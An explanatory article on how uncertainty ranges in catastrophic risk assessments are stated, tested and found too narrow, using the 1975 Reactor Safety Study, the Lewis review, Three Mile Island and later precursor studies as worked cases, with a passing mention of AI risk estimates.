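# Overconfident uncertainty ranges in catastrophic risk assessments, and what they imply for AI risk estimates

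## What does a stated uncertainty range claim, and how can it be wrong?

A risk assessment estimates how likely a harmful event is, or how much harm it would do. Engineers make these assessments for nuclear reactors and spacecraft, seismologists for earthquakes, and epidemiologists for disease outbreaks. Assessors usually give a range along with their best estimate, and the people who rely on the assessment read the range as a measure of how far off the estimate might be. Several well-known assessments gave a range that was far too narrow, or no range at all. Researchers and forecasters now also estimate the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe, and those estimates raise the same problem, with less of a record to check them against.

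An uncertainty range is an interval that an assessor states for an unknown quantity, together with the probability that the true value lies inside it. A range such as "between 75 and 95" is too vague to check unless the assessor adds a probability, such as 90 percent. Assessors usually split the remaining 10 percent evenly between the two sides, so a 90 percent range runs from the 5th percentile, which the true value has a 5 percent chance of falling below, to the 95th percentile, which it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. The median is the 50th percentile, with half the probability on either side. The mean is the average of all the possible values, each weighted by its probability. The mean and median are equal on a symmetrical bell curve but can be far apart on the lopsided distributions that analysts use for very small probabilities.

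### Ten ranges and their outcomes

Suppose that two forecasters each state a 90% range for next week's hospital admissions in ten towns. The figures here are invented.

| Town | Admissions | A's 90% range | Outcome against A's range | B's 90% range | Outcome against B's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 75–95 | inside | 50–90 | inside |
| 2 | 124 | 130–150 | below | 105–145 | inside |
| 3 | 67 | 50–70 | inside | 25–65 | above |
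| 4 | 207 | 200–220 | inside | 175–215 | inside |
| 5 | 142 | 110–130 | above | 85–125 | above |
| 6 | 104 | 85–105 | inside | 60–100 | above |
| 7 | 167 | 165–185 | inside | 140–180 | inside |
| 8 | 64 | 40–60 | above | 15–55 | above |
| 9 | 212 | 220–240 | below | 195–235 | inside |
| 10 | 162 | 150–170 | inside | 125–165 | inside |

Coverage is the share of a set of ranges that contain the true value. Six of Forecaster A's ranges do, so A's coverage is 60 percent. The surprise rate is the share that miss the true value, which is 40 percent for A, who had allowed for 10 percent. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and the frequencies observed over many judgments. With perfect calibration, 90% ranges have 90 percent coverage and 50% ranges have 50 percent coverage. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) used this standard to review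 two decades of psychological experiments and weather forecasts. Epidemiologists still use a similar measure. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, computes coverage for a given date as the proportion of locations whose ranges contain the outcome.

Ten ranges are a small sample. If a forecaster's 90% ranges are sound and the misses are independent, exactly two misses in ten will occur about 19 percent of the time, so two misses are weak evidence of overconfidence. Four or more will occur only about 1.3 percent of the time, so A's record is already suspicious. These percentages don't hold if the misses share a cause. One wave of influenza can push all ten towns above their ranges in the same week, and those ten misses are then little more evidence than a single miss.

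### Width and position

The two forecasters have the same coverage but made different mistakes. A's misses fall on both sides, two above and two below, so the middle of A's ranges was about right but the ranges were too narrow for the probability attached to them. This error of width is called overconfidence. If A doubled the width of every range, from 20 admissions to 40, only town 5 would fall outside its range.

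B's ranges are already 40 admissions wide. In all four of B's misses, the actual number was above the range, because B's central estimates are consistently about 15 admissions too low. This kind of error, where the ranges are in the wrong position, is called bias. If B moves every range up by 15, again only town 5 remains outside. B could also reach 90 percent coverage by widening the ranges, but they would have to grow from 40 admissions to 58, and their centers would still be too low.

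*EpiFlow* uses "overconfident" more broadly, for any model whose coverage falls below the stated level, which would include both forecasters. The narrower sense is more useful for correcting a range, because low coverage alone doesn't show whether to widen the range or move it.

Coverage is also a weak test because a forecaster can always score 100 percent by stating absurdly wide ranges. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) therefore recommends making ranges as narrow as possible while roughly keeping their stated coverage. Forecasters have a score that rewards both. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes a version for COVID-19 forecasts that splits into a measure of width and separate penalties for predicting too much and too little. It is built from scores for single ranges. Each of these is the width of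 the range plus, if the outcome falls outside, a penalty proportional to the distance by which it missed. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times that distance. Lower scores are better. A averages 80 per range and B averages 104, while the corrected ranges average 44 even though they are twice as wide as A's. The separate penalties also help identify the fault, because A is penalized for predicting both too much and too little, and B only for predicting too little.

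Stated ranges are very often too narrow. In the experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, 20 to 50 percent of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2 percent. Friedman (2025) found in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* that national security officials were overwhelmingly overconfident across more than 60,000 assessments of uncertainty.

### Ranges for very small probabilities

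An assessor may be unsure whether the chance of a reactor accident is closer to 1 in 10,000 a year or 1 in a million, and so thinks of the uncertainty in multiples, where the true figure could be ten times the estimate or a tenth of it. Analysts usually express this with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This distribution has no values below zero, as a probability requires, and has a long tail towards high values.

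The usual measure of spread for a lognormal distribution is the error factor, the number by which one multiplies and divides the median to get the ends of the 90% range. With a median of 1 in 100,000 and an error factor of 10, the range runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. The mean follows from formulas that Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, in *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, set out for NASA analysts. Write σ for the standard deviation of the logarithm:

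σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645 = 2.303 / 1.645 = 1.40

mean = median × exp(σ² / 2) = 1 in 100,000 × 2.66

The mean is about 2.7 in 100,000, nearly three times the median, because high values pull it up. The 5 percent of the distribution above 1 in 10,000, which is outside the stated range, contributes about 40 percent of the mean.

Widening a range can therefore shift most of the distribution towards lower failure rates, even though the analyst is admitting to knowing less. Britton and colleagues give the example of a component with a reported rate of 50 failures per million hours. If the analyst treats 50 as the median, raising the error factor from 3 to 9 increases the mean from 62 to 122. If the analyst treats 50 as the mean and holds it there, the same change lowers the median from 40 to about 20. Britton and colleagues report that aerospace analysts typically hold the mean fixed, often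 without a strong reason, and they recommend fixing the median instead.

Probabilistic risk assessment uses these distributions as inputs. It calculates the probability of an accident by combining the failure probabilities of parts and human actions through logic diagrams. The calculation uses the error factors of the parts to produce a range for the whole, so any overconfidence in them carries over to that range. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that when assessors make their ranges too narrow at several levels of an analysis, the errors compound.

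### When can an outcome contradict a range?

People eventually measure the size of an earthquake, the number of deaths in an epidemic and the area of sea ice in September, and each measurement falls inside or outside the stated range. One miss is weak evidence that a range was wrong, since a sound 90% range misses one time in ten, but a larger miss is stronger evidence. In town 5, Forecaster A gave a range of 110 to 130 and the outcome was 142. If A had a bell curve in mind, A was putting the chance of an outcome that high at about 1 in 7,000. It is much easier to believe that the range was wrong than that something so unlikely happened.

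A range for the probability of a rare event is harder to test, because nobody observes the probability. Failure rates are not physical quantities, as Britton and colleagues put it, so analysts have to infer them. If the range is again 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, now for the yearly chance of an accident at one reactor, a year without an accident fits both ends almost equally well. Even a thousand reactor-years without an accident (ten reactors for a century, say) would hardly favour one end over the other, since the probability of such a record is about 90 percent at the top of the range and 99.9 percent at the bottom.

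An accident is far more informative, but it may not settle the matter either. If one happens in the first year, applying Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, raises the median from 1 in 100,000 to about 7 in 100,000. That is a large revision, but the new median is still inside the original range, so the assessor can plausibly say that the range was sound and the accident was bad luck.

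Lichtenstein and colleagues noted that someone who gives a statement a 70 percent chance of being true may still have judged well if it proves false, but that something is wrong with an assessor who gives 70 percent to each of 10,000 independent statements when only 25 prove true. Rare catastrophes don't provide that many cases, so anyone who wants to test an uncertainty range for one has to look for indirect evidence, such as near misses, component failures, or the same assessors' record on questions whose answers are now known.

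### What a range usually leaves out

Assessors can be unsure for different reasons, and a stated range seldom covers them all. One reason is chance variation in the world. A pump with a known failure rate will start on one occasion and fail on another, and more study of the pump will not remove that variation. A range for next week's admissions has to include variation of this kind. An accident probability already accounts for it, so the width of a range for that probability shows how unsure the assessor is of its value.

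*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), a handbook for the US nuclear regulator, distinguishes within that ignorance between uncertainty about parameters and uncertainty about the model. Parameters are the numbers that go into the calculation, such as a pump's failure rate or the chance that an operator makes a mistake. The model is the structure that connects them: which failures lead to which accidents, and whether one failure makes another more likely. The handbook puts missing risks in a third category, completeness uncertainty, though it is reasonable to regard them as another way for a model to be wrong.

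A wrong assumption in the model can put the true risk outside the stated range, even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps of the same type. Each fails on 1 demand in 100, with an error factor of 3. If the pumps fail independently, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000. The analyst uses one failure rate for both pumps, so any error in that rate counts twice, and the 90% range for losing both runs from about 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 1,100. Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, such as a maintenance error that disables both pumps at once, which engineers call common-cause failure. At the same central failure rate, the chance of losing both pumps becomes about 1 in 925, which is above the top of the range.

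Most stated ranges cover little beyond uncertainty in the parameters. Drouin and colleagues describe methods for parameter uncertainty as fairly mature, and analysts routinely put probability distributions on the inputs. When analysts are unsure which model is right, they typically pick one and test how much the result changes under other assumptions. Earthquake hazard analysis is an exception, because analysts in that field often run several competing models and give each a weight. Regulatory Guide 1.174, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), states that the parameter distributions express the analyst's beliefs "conditional on the underlying model being correct". It also says that the size of risks the analysis omits is difficult, if not impossible, to determine, and gives the influence of organizational performance as an example.

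Laboratory measurements have a similar gap. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, point out that physicists have to use judgment to allow for systematic errors, which come from faults in the apparatus or theory that repeated readings will not reveal. They compared past values of physical constants with later ones and found that the reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors.

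### Risk limits

A risk limit is the highest probability of a given harm that a regulator or developer will accept. For example, under its guide, the NRC uses a figure of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for damage to the reactor core when it decides whether a plant may make certain changes that raise the risk slightly. The NRC first compares the mean of the distribution with this figure, but it treats the guide's boundaries as indicative and leaves room for judgment.

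The mean of a lognormal distribution depends on its spread as well as its median, so the width of the range matters even when only the mean is compared with the limit. An assessor who gets the median right but makes the range too narrow will report too low a mean, and can put a risk below the limit when it belongs above it.

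## What did the 1978 Lewis review find wrong with the reactor study's ranges?

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study*, which engineers usually call WASH-1400. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power, and reviewers soon judged its uncertainty range too narrow. The study estimated the risk to the American public from accidents at commercial reactors and compared it with familiar risks such as fires, air crashes and earthquakes. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began it in 1972, and it took about 60 people three years.

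In 1957 the Commission published an estimate of how much harm a large reactor accident could do, but it had no method for calculating how likely such an accident was. Bartel's NRC history of the study, *WASH-1400* (2016), reports that some experts refused to give the Commission a number because doing so would support the idea that a number was possible. Rasmussen's team could not count past accidents, because commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, an accident in which the fuel overheats and melts. According to the study, a plant could release large amounts of radioactivity only if its fuel melted.

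### From valves and pumps to a core melt

The team therefore calculated the probability of a core melt from the failures of parts, which are more common. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. Each path is an accident sequence, and some end in a core melt. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the broken components, operator errors and maintenance errors that could cause it. If the system fails only when two parts both fail, the analyst multiplies the parts' failure probabilities, provided that the failures are independent. If either failure is enough, the analyst can add the probabilities, as long as they are small.

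Suppose (the figures are again invented) that an emergency cooling system has the two independent pumps from the earlier example, which fail together 1 time in 10,000 when needed, and a valve that fails 1 time in 1,000. If the system fails when both pumps fail or when the valve fails, it fails 11 times in 10,000. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, the probability of a break followed by a loss of emergency cooling is about 1 in a million per reactor per year. Rasmussen's team screened thousands of sequences in this way and added up the probabilities of those that mattered.

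The total probability of a core melt was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year across the 100 reactors that the team expected by about 1980. Notes beneath the study's charts gave the uncertainty in the probabilities as a factor of 5 either way, so the range for a core melt was 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. The team generally reported medians, and later analysts read the ends of the range as the 5th and 95th percentiles, so 5 was an error factor in the sense used above. If the distribution were lognormal, the mean would be about 1 in 12,000.

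### "We cannot say by how much"

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that held hearings on the study, told the NRC in 1977 that many people thought the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. He asked for an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC instead appointed seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to carry out a technical review. Some had criticized the study, some had defended it, and others had taken no part in the dispute.

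In the summary of their September 1978 *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low. They were "certain that the error bands are understated", but could not say by how much. In their list of findings, they wrote only that they "believe" this, but described the bounds on the accident probabilities as in general "greatly understated". In the chapter on statistics, they called the factor of 5 too small and explained that they hadn't had time to produce a better one.

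The panel judged the study overconfident but left open whether it was also biased. It could be certain that the range was too narrow without knowing how wide it should be, because it had found several sources of uncertainty that the calculation left out or understated. Including them would widen the range even if nobody knew whether each error had made the estimate too high or too low.

### What the factor of 5 left out

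The reactor study had little data to work from. In some cases the team derived an entire probability distribution from a few data points, and there was no direct experience of failure in the steel vessel that holds the reactor core. Many of the failure rates came from equipment outside the nuclear industry. Lewis and colleagues thought using those rates was the best the team could have done, but applying them to the extreme conditions of a reactor accident took engineering judgment, and the range should have reflected that.

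The team also recognized some uncertainties but did not carry them through to the final answer. The panel's examples were control rod failure, some of the ways the containment building could fail, and the effects of radiation on health. The last affects the estimated harm rather than the core-melt probability.

Rasmussen's team also studied only two reactors in detail, one of each main American type, and applied the results to 98 others without estimating how much uncertainty that added. One of the two had a device that automatically shut off its recirculation pumps, which cut the calculated probability of a core melt after a failed shutdown by a factor of 10. Many other reactors lacked the device in 1975, and some still lacked it when the panel reported.

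The hardest omission to measure was accidents nobody had thought of. In its summary, the NRC conceded that there was no way to prove the list complete, but called it unlikely that the team had overlooked an accident that would significantly change the overall risk. The panel was less sure, and was not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error contributed as little as the study claimed. But in the three years since publication, nobody had found a new accident sequence that would double or triple the total risk. Some members concluded that missing sequences could raise the risk by a small multiple at most, while others had "a nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up.

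Operating experience was too limited to settle the argument. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. Even if the true rate had been 1 in 300 per reactor-year, nearly 70 times the study's estimate, there would have been a 37 percent chance of seeing no core melts in that time.

### Three control rods

The panel's other main reason was common-cause failure, and one calculation shows how the study could get this wrong. Operators stop the chain reaction in a boiling water reactor by inserting control rods. The team wanted the probability that three particular adjacent rods would fail together. Test data showed that one rod fails about 1 time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). No one knew how often a shared fault would also disable its neighbours, so the team built two models to set lower and upper bounds on the probability.

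- In the lower model the rods fail independently, so the probability is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹².
- In the upper model, when one rod fails, there is a 1 percent chance that all three do, so the probability is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶.

The two answers differ by a factor of a million. The team combined them by taking their geometric mean, √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or 1 in a billion, and called this the square-root bounding model. The method assumes that the uncertainty is lognormal and that the two answers lie equally far on either side of its median.

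Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They considered the lower figure absurdly low and saw no reason to think that the two models were symmetrically placed or that the distribution was lognormal. With a normal distribution, the same two models would give their arithmetic average, about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times the geometric mean. That average has no better evidence behind it, but it hardly depends on the lower figure. If the lower figure were 100 times smaller, the geometric mean would be 10 times smaller, without any new evidence about control rods.

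Using 10⁻⁹ also hides the spread between the two models. If their estimates are taken as the ends of a 90% range, the error factor is 1,000 and the mean of the lognormal distribution is about 7 × 10⁻⁶, which is higher than the upper estimate. An analyst who passes only the median to the next stage leaves out nearly all of that risk. The panel would have preferred the team to give bounds, if they were narrow enough to be useful, and carry them through the rest of the calculation.

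This was an extreme case, and the panel did not think it mattered more to the overall result than other parts of the study. They suggested it attracted the most anger because it was mathematically well defined, so critics could prove it wrong. The discrepancy was much smaller for the reactor's whole shutdown system. The shutdown system of a US-designed boiling water reactor had failed during a test in Germany, and NRC staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years. Assuming monthly tests, a failure would go undetected for about two weeks, which gives a probability of about 6 in 100,000 that the system would not work when needed. That was four to five times the study's figure, though it rests on a single event.

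### What the panel defended

Lewis and colleagues still called probabilistic risk assessment a sound method and urged the NRC to use it more, above all to decide which accidents deserved attention. The reactor study had found that small coolant leaks, disturbances that force a reactor to shut down, and human error were important contributors to the risk, and the panel complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this.

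The panel also defended the use of subjective probabilities, which critics had dismissed as mere opinion. It gave the example of horse racing, where the starting odds are the opinions of experienced people and agree well with the results over time. Rasmussen's team had used judgment for individual steps, mostly ones that engineers knew well, rather than to guess the probability of a core melt. The panel was concerned only about using judgment for events with no record at all, such as the failure of the reactor vessel.

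The panel also accepted most of the study's lognormal fits. Some of the data did not look lognormal, and in places every data point lay on one side of the fitted curve, but the panel judged that the choice of distribution was unlikely to cause an error of more than a factor of two or three.

Some of the study's faults made the risk look too high. The team had been unable to account for operators improvising during an accident, as they did during the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It also used cautious assumptions from regulation throughout the study. Finally, it sorted radioactive releases into categories by size, then added to each category 10 percent of its neighbours' probabilities. When a category's own probability was very small, the added amount was far larger. The panel called this practice "plain wrong" and said there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the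 risk. The panel could not work out the net effect of the study's faults, because these ones raised the estimate while its treatment of common-cause failures and the accidents it left out probably lowered it.

One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, went further in two footnotes. He doubted that anyone could apply the method to something as complex as a nuclear plant well enough to be highly confident that the probability of a core melt was far below the upper limit set by experience. In 1978 that limit was no lower than about 1 in a few hundred per year. If he was right, the study could still be useful for ranking accidents, but it could not firmly support its claim to have shown a much lower risk.

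### The industry's reply

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the American electric utilities, published a reply in 1979. In it, EPRI's contractor, Science Applications, compared the panel's criticisms with those it had made when it reviewed a draft of the study in 1975. Most of the contractor's original project staff had worked on the study, so it was not a neutral party. According to EPRI's abstract, the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

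Erdmann and Kelly (1979), who summarized the comparison for EPRI in *Probabilistic Safety Analysis V*, cited the panel's phrase "greatly understated" as a point of disagreement, although the second figure looks like a concession to the panel. Their calculation shows that the dispute was mostly about where the range should lie. They gave a factor, partly by judgment, to each item they thought the study had treated inadequately. Three of these lowered the median by a combined factor of 12: 2 for a learning curve, 3 for operator behaviour and human error, and 2 for the location of pipe breaks and steam explosions together. Two others added uncertainty, a factor of 3 for extending the results from two plants to 100 and a factor of 10 for inconsistencies in the analysis.

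Independent errors do not all reach their extremes at once, so Erdmann and Kelly combined the uncertainty factors by adding the squares of their logarithms and taking the square root. The factors of 3 and 10 make about 13. Combining that with the original factor of 5 gives

exp √((ln 5)² + (ln 13)²) ≈ 20

rather than the 65 that simple multiplication would give. The "factor of 13" in the abstract is therefore the extra uncertainty, and the new error factor is four times the old one. The table applies these figures to the probability of a core melt per reactor per year. The last row keeps the wider range but leaves out the downward shift, and the means assume a lognormal distribution.

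| Version | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASH-1400, error factor 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Erdmann and Kelly, error factor 20 | 1 in 4.8 million | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 46,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Error factor 20, median unchanged | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 1,000 |

The industry's range is much wider than the study's, but even its upper end is lower than the study's upper end. EPRI could therefore accept that the study had understated its uncertainty and still deny that reactors might be more dangerous than the study had claimed. The abstract applies the factor of 12 to the mean, but Erdmann and Kelly apply it to the median. If the median falls by a factor of 12 while the error factor rises to 20, the mean falls by a factor of only about 4.

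The last row shows how much the shift matters. With the wider range and the original median, the mean would be above 1 in 10,000, the NRC's current guide for core damage, whereas the study's own mean was just below it. The evidence for the shift was weaker than the evidence for the extra width. It rested largely on judgments about operators and future improvement. The panel also thought the study gave operators too little credit, but it had declined to estimate the net effect. According to the abstract, the study could not have been too optimistic by as much as a factor of 4, a conclusion that Erdmann and Kelly called tentative.

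In a 2015 lecture that Bartel quotes, Robert Budnitz, a member of the panel, said the study's accident frequencies had turned out "more or less right" but that the team had underestimated its uncertainties "by a good deal".

### The NRC withdraws its endorsement

The Reactor Safety Study expressly left it to wider society to judge whether the risk of nuclear power was acceptable. But its summary invited readers to make that judgment by stating that 100 reactors were about as likely to cause an accident killing 1,000 people as a meteorite was to kill that many in an American city, about 1 chance in a million a year. In 1974 Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice, even though the odds of a reactor accident, unlike those in poker, were not known exactly.

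Lewis and colleagues found that people had misused the study to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable, and had perhaps also relied on its absolute figures too early, without realizing how uncertain those figures were. They asked the NRC to discourage both. They singled out the summary, the part most policymakers read, for underemphasizing the uncertainty in the probabilities and not adequately describing the full consequences of an accident.

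The NRC responded on January 18, 1979, ten weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island, with a policy statement withdrawing "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary. The commissioners agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate and accepted the panel's conclusion that nobody should use the absolute values of the risks uncritically. *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (Chilk, 1979), issued the same day, required staff to send the review and the policy statement to everyone known to have received the study, and to attach both documents whenever they distributed the study in the future.

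## How did the reactor study's numbers compare with later accidents and near misses?

On March 28, 1979, the main pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) put American operating experience from 1969 through 1979 at 432 reactor-years. One accident in 432 reactor-years is 46 times the reactor study's median of 1 in 20,000.

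That ratio is based on a single accident, which is too little data to estimate the rate precisely. If the true rate had been the study's median of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in 432 reactor-years would have been about 2 percent. At the top of the study's range, 1 in 4,000, it would have been about 10 percent. A standard 90 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 8,400 to 1 in 91, which excludes the study's median but includes the top of its range.

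The accident is also a better test of where the range lies than of how wide it is. The table shows the chance of an accident averaged over each of three ranges from the dispute over the Lewis review, again assuming lognormal distributions.

| Range | Median | Error factor | Chance of at least one core melt in 432 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASH-1400 | 1 in 20,000 | 5 | 3.3% |
| Same median, wider range | 1 in 20,000 | 20 | 7.4% |
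| Erdmann and Kelly | 1 in 240,000 | 20 | 0.9% |

The accident was only about twice as likely under the wider range as under the original range with the same median, so it is weak evidence that the study was overconfident. It is stronger evidence against the industry's proposal to lower the median by a factor of 12. Someone who believed the original range and applied Bayes' theorem after the accident would have raised the median to about 1 in 8,000, which is still inside that range.

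All of this assumes that Three Mile Island was a core melt in the study's sense, which is debatable. Only part of the core melted, and the reactor vessel and containment building held, whereas Rasmussen's team had assumed that the containment would fail in every core melt. If the accident doesn't count, the American record to 1979 has no core melts. That outcome had a 98 percent chance at the study's median rate, but it would still have had a 65 percent chance at a rate 20 times higher.

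The study did better on the type of accident. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that the accident was of the most probable type in WASH-1400's analysis of a similar reactor, according to a committee that reviewed the NRC's later risk work (Taylor, 1990, *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*). Minogue (1983), who directed research at the NRC, was more guarded, however. He wrote in *Interim Research Information Letter 136* that analysts could readily predict which systems would fail, but that their models poorly represented operators who take a wrong action, as they did at Three Mile Island.

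### Counting near misses

The Lewis panel had urged the NRC to analyse near misses as well as accidents. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) did this for 1969 to 1979, using plant owners' reports of equipment failures and other incidents. They screened about 19,400 reports, examined 529 in detail and identified 169 "precursors", events that could have been part of a chain leading to severe core damage. For each, they estimated the probability that it would have led to such damage.

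One precursor occurred at the Maine Yankee plant in 1973, when a test after an ice storm showed that ice had jammed the valves supplying water to two emergency pumps. Nobody had needed the pumps, so the analysts had to ask what would have happened if a small coolant leak had occurred while the valves were stuck. The NRC's *Proposed Minutes for the ACRS Subcommittee Meeting on Reliability and Probabilistic Assessment* (1983) reproduces a record of the event that gives the duration as 360 hours, about 4 percent of a year. If such leaks happened once in 100 reactor-years (a figure chosen for illustration), the chance of one during those 360 hours would be about 4 in 10,000. The analysts would then multiply this by the probability that the remaining safety systems also failed.

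They also had to judge whether operators could have repaired a failed system in time. A failure counted as one tenth if operators could easily correct it from the control room, as one half if they could correct it at the equipment itself, and in full if it had no quick remedy.

Minarick and Kukielka added up the probabilities for the 52 most serious precursors and divided by 432 reactor-years. They estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. Even the lower figure was about seven times the top of the reactor study's range.

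Three events accounted for most of the total. Three Mile Island counted as 1 accident, because the damage had happened. The 1975 cable fire at Browns Ferry counted as 0.39. A 1978 incident at Rancho Seco in California, where a dropped light bulb cut the power to instruments and a steam generator boiled dry, counted as 0.25. Together they make up 1.64 of the roughly 1.94 accidents implied by the higher estimate. The other 49 events add only about 7 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years.

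The precursor study had no formal uncertainty range, but William Cottrell of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which managed the work, wrote in the preface that the estimate could be too low by a factor of 2 or 3, or too high by a factor of 10 to 100. That range extends low enough to include the reactor study's median, and Cottrell thought it quite likely that the two studies did not differ significantly.

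### The industry's lower figure

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities had set up after Three Mile Island, reviewed the precursor study in September 1982. Minogue reports that INPO concluded the study's estimate was too high by a factor of 30. Dividing the published figures by 30 gives 6 to 15 per 100,000 reactor-years, which is within the reactor study's range.

Much of the disagreement came down to judgments about recovery. Both groups drew similar event trees for the Browns Ferry fire but used very different probabilities:

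| Failure during the Browns Ferry fire | Precursor study | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure cooling | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Lowering the reactor's pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure cooling | 0.1 | 0.01 |

With these changes INPO cut the estimated probability of severe core damage from 0.39 to less than 0.004. Each group applied its own engineering judgment to the same event rather than drawing its numbers from a long record of similar fires. Basin and colleagues attributed the gap largely to systematic bias between the two groups.

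INPO also extended the count of reactor-years into 1982 without adding the precursors that occurred after 1979, and it gave credit for repairs and new procedures introduced in response to Three Mile Island and other accidents. Those improvements matter for estimating the risk in 1982, but they can't show that the 1975 estimate was right about the plants as they were before the improvements were made.

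INPO argued more convincingly that the analysts had left equipment that plants actually had out of the event trees, and had given operators too little credit for improvising. NRC staff objected to counting Three Mile Island as a full accident. To treat it like the other precursors, the analysts would have had to start from an early stage, such as the stuck valve, and estimate the chance that operators would fail to recover. Minarick conceded that the higher estimate might be three times too high because the calculation had treated related failures as independent. The same assumption had made the risk look smaller in the control rod calculation described earlier.

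The team also made errors in the other direction. When they searched a tenth of the reports again, they found four precursors they had missed, and estimated that their first search had caught about 83 percent of the total. They had also given a low probability to an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that closely resembled the start of the Three Mile Island accident. According to the NRC minutes, Minarick explained that the plant's report had not adequately described what happened to the emergency cooling.

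After considering the reviews, Minarick's team lowered the estimate only slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000. Basin and colleagues advised treating the figure as a rough indicator of past performance and thought that comparing it with a risk assessment of a particular plant had no real meaning. Like Minarick and Kukielka, they worked for Science Applications, and their chairman, Erdmann, had helped write the utilities' reply to the Lewis panel.

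Minogue nevertheless compared WASH-1400 with the average of the risk assessments published by early 1983, which was about 3 cases of severe core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. This is slightly above the top of WASH-1400's range, and it doesn't depend on how anyone counts Three Mile Island. Because it averages point estimates for a few plants, it is more comparable to WASH-1400's mean, 1 in 12,000, than to its median, and it is nearly four times that mean. It also gives some support to the Lewis panel's complaint about extending the results from two reactors to all the others.

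### Failure rates of individual systems

Pumps, valves and power supplies fail much more often than cores melt, so their failure rates are a better test of the study's inputs. Minarick and Kukielka found that many of the rates they derived from operating reports were within a factor of 10 of the reactor study's medians. The agreement was worse for three safety functions, including the auxiliary feedwater system, which is the backup water supply for the steam generators. Closed valves initially blocked that system at Three Mile Island.

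WASH-1400 also underestimated how often small coolant leaks occur. In the NRC's *Discussion of ORNL Report, "Potential Precursors to Severe Core Damage"* (1982), Robert Bernero, who ran the commission's risk analysis division, told the commissioners that such leaks had proved about ten times more frequent than the study had assumed. Rasmussen's team had taken its pipe failure rates from places such as oil refineries.

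Agreement within a factor of 10 is weak support for the study's ranges, since its error factor for the final core-melt probability was only 5. A proper coverage test would count how many observed failure rates fell inside the individual 90% ranges. The operating data also had limits. Minogue noted that the failure probability for auxiliary feedwater came from just eight events.

### The same two plants, fifteen years later

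The NRC later repeated the exercise in NUREG-1150, a study of five plants that used better data and treated uncertainty more formally. Two of the plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, were the reactors that Rasmussen's team had examined. The review committee, which included Rasmussen, compared the results in Taylor. The table converts figures from that comparison for accidents that start inside the plant, excluding earthquakes and other external causes.

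| Plant and study | Median per reactor-year | 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surry, WASH-1400 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 2,900 | 5.8 |
| Surry, NUREG-1150 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 7,800 | 5.6 |
| Peach Bottom, WASH-1400 | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 7,700 | 4.5 |
| Peach Bottom, NUREG-1150 | 1 in 530,000 | 1 in 77,000 | 6.8 |

The new median for Surry was well inside the old range. For Peach Bottom, if the old range extended as far below its median as above it, its lower end was about 1 in 155,000. The new median would then be below the old range, and the two ranges would barely overlap.

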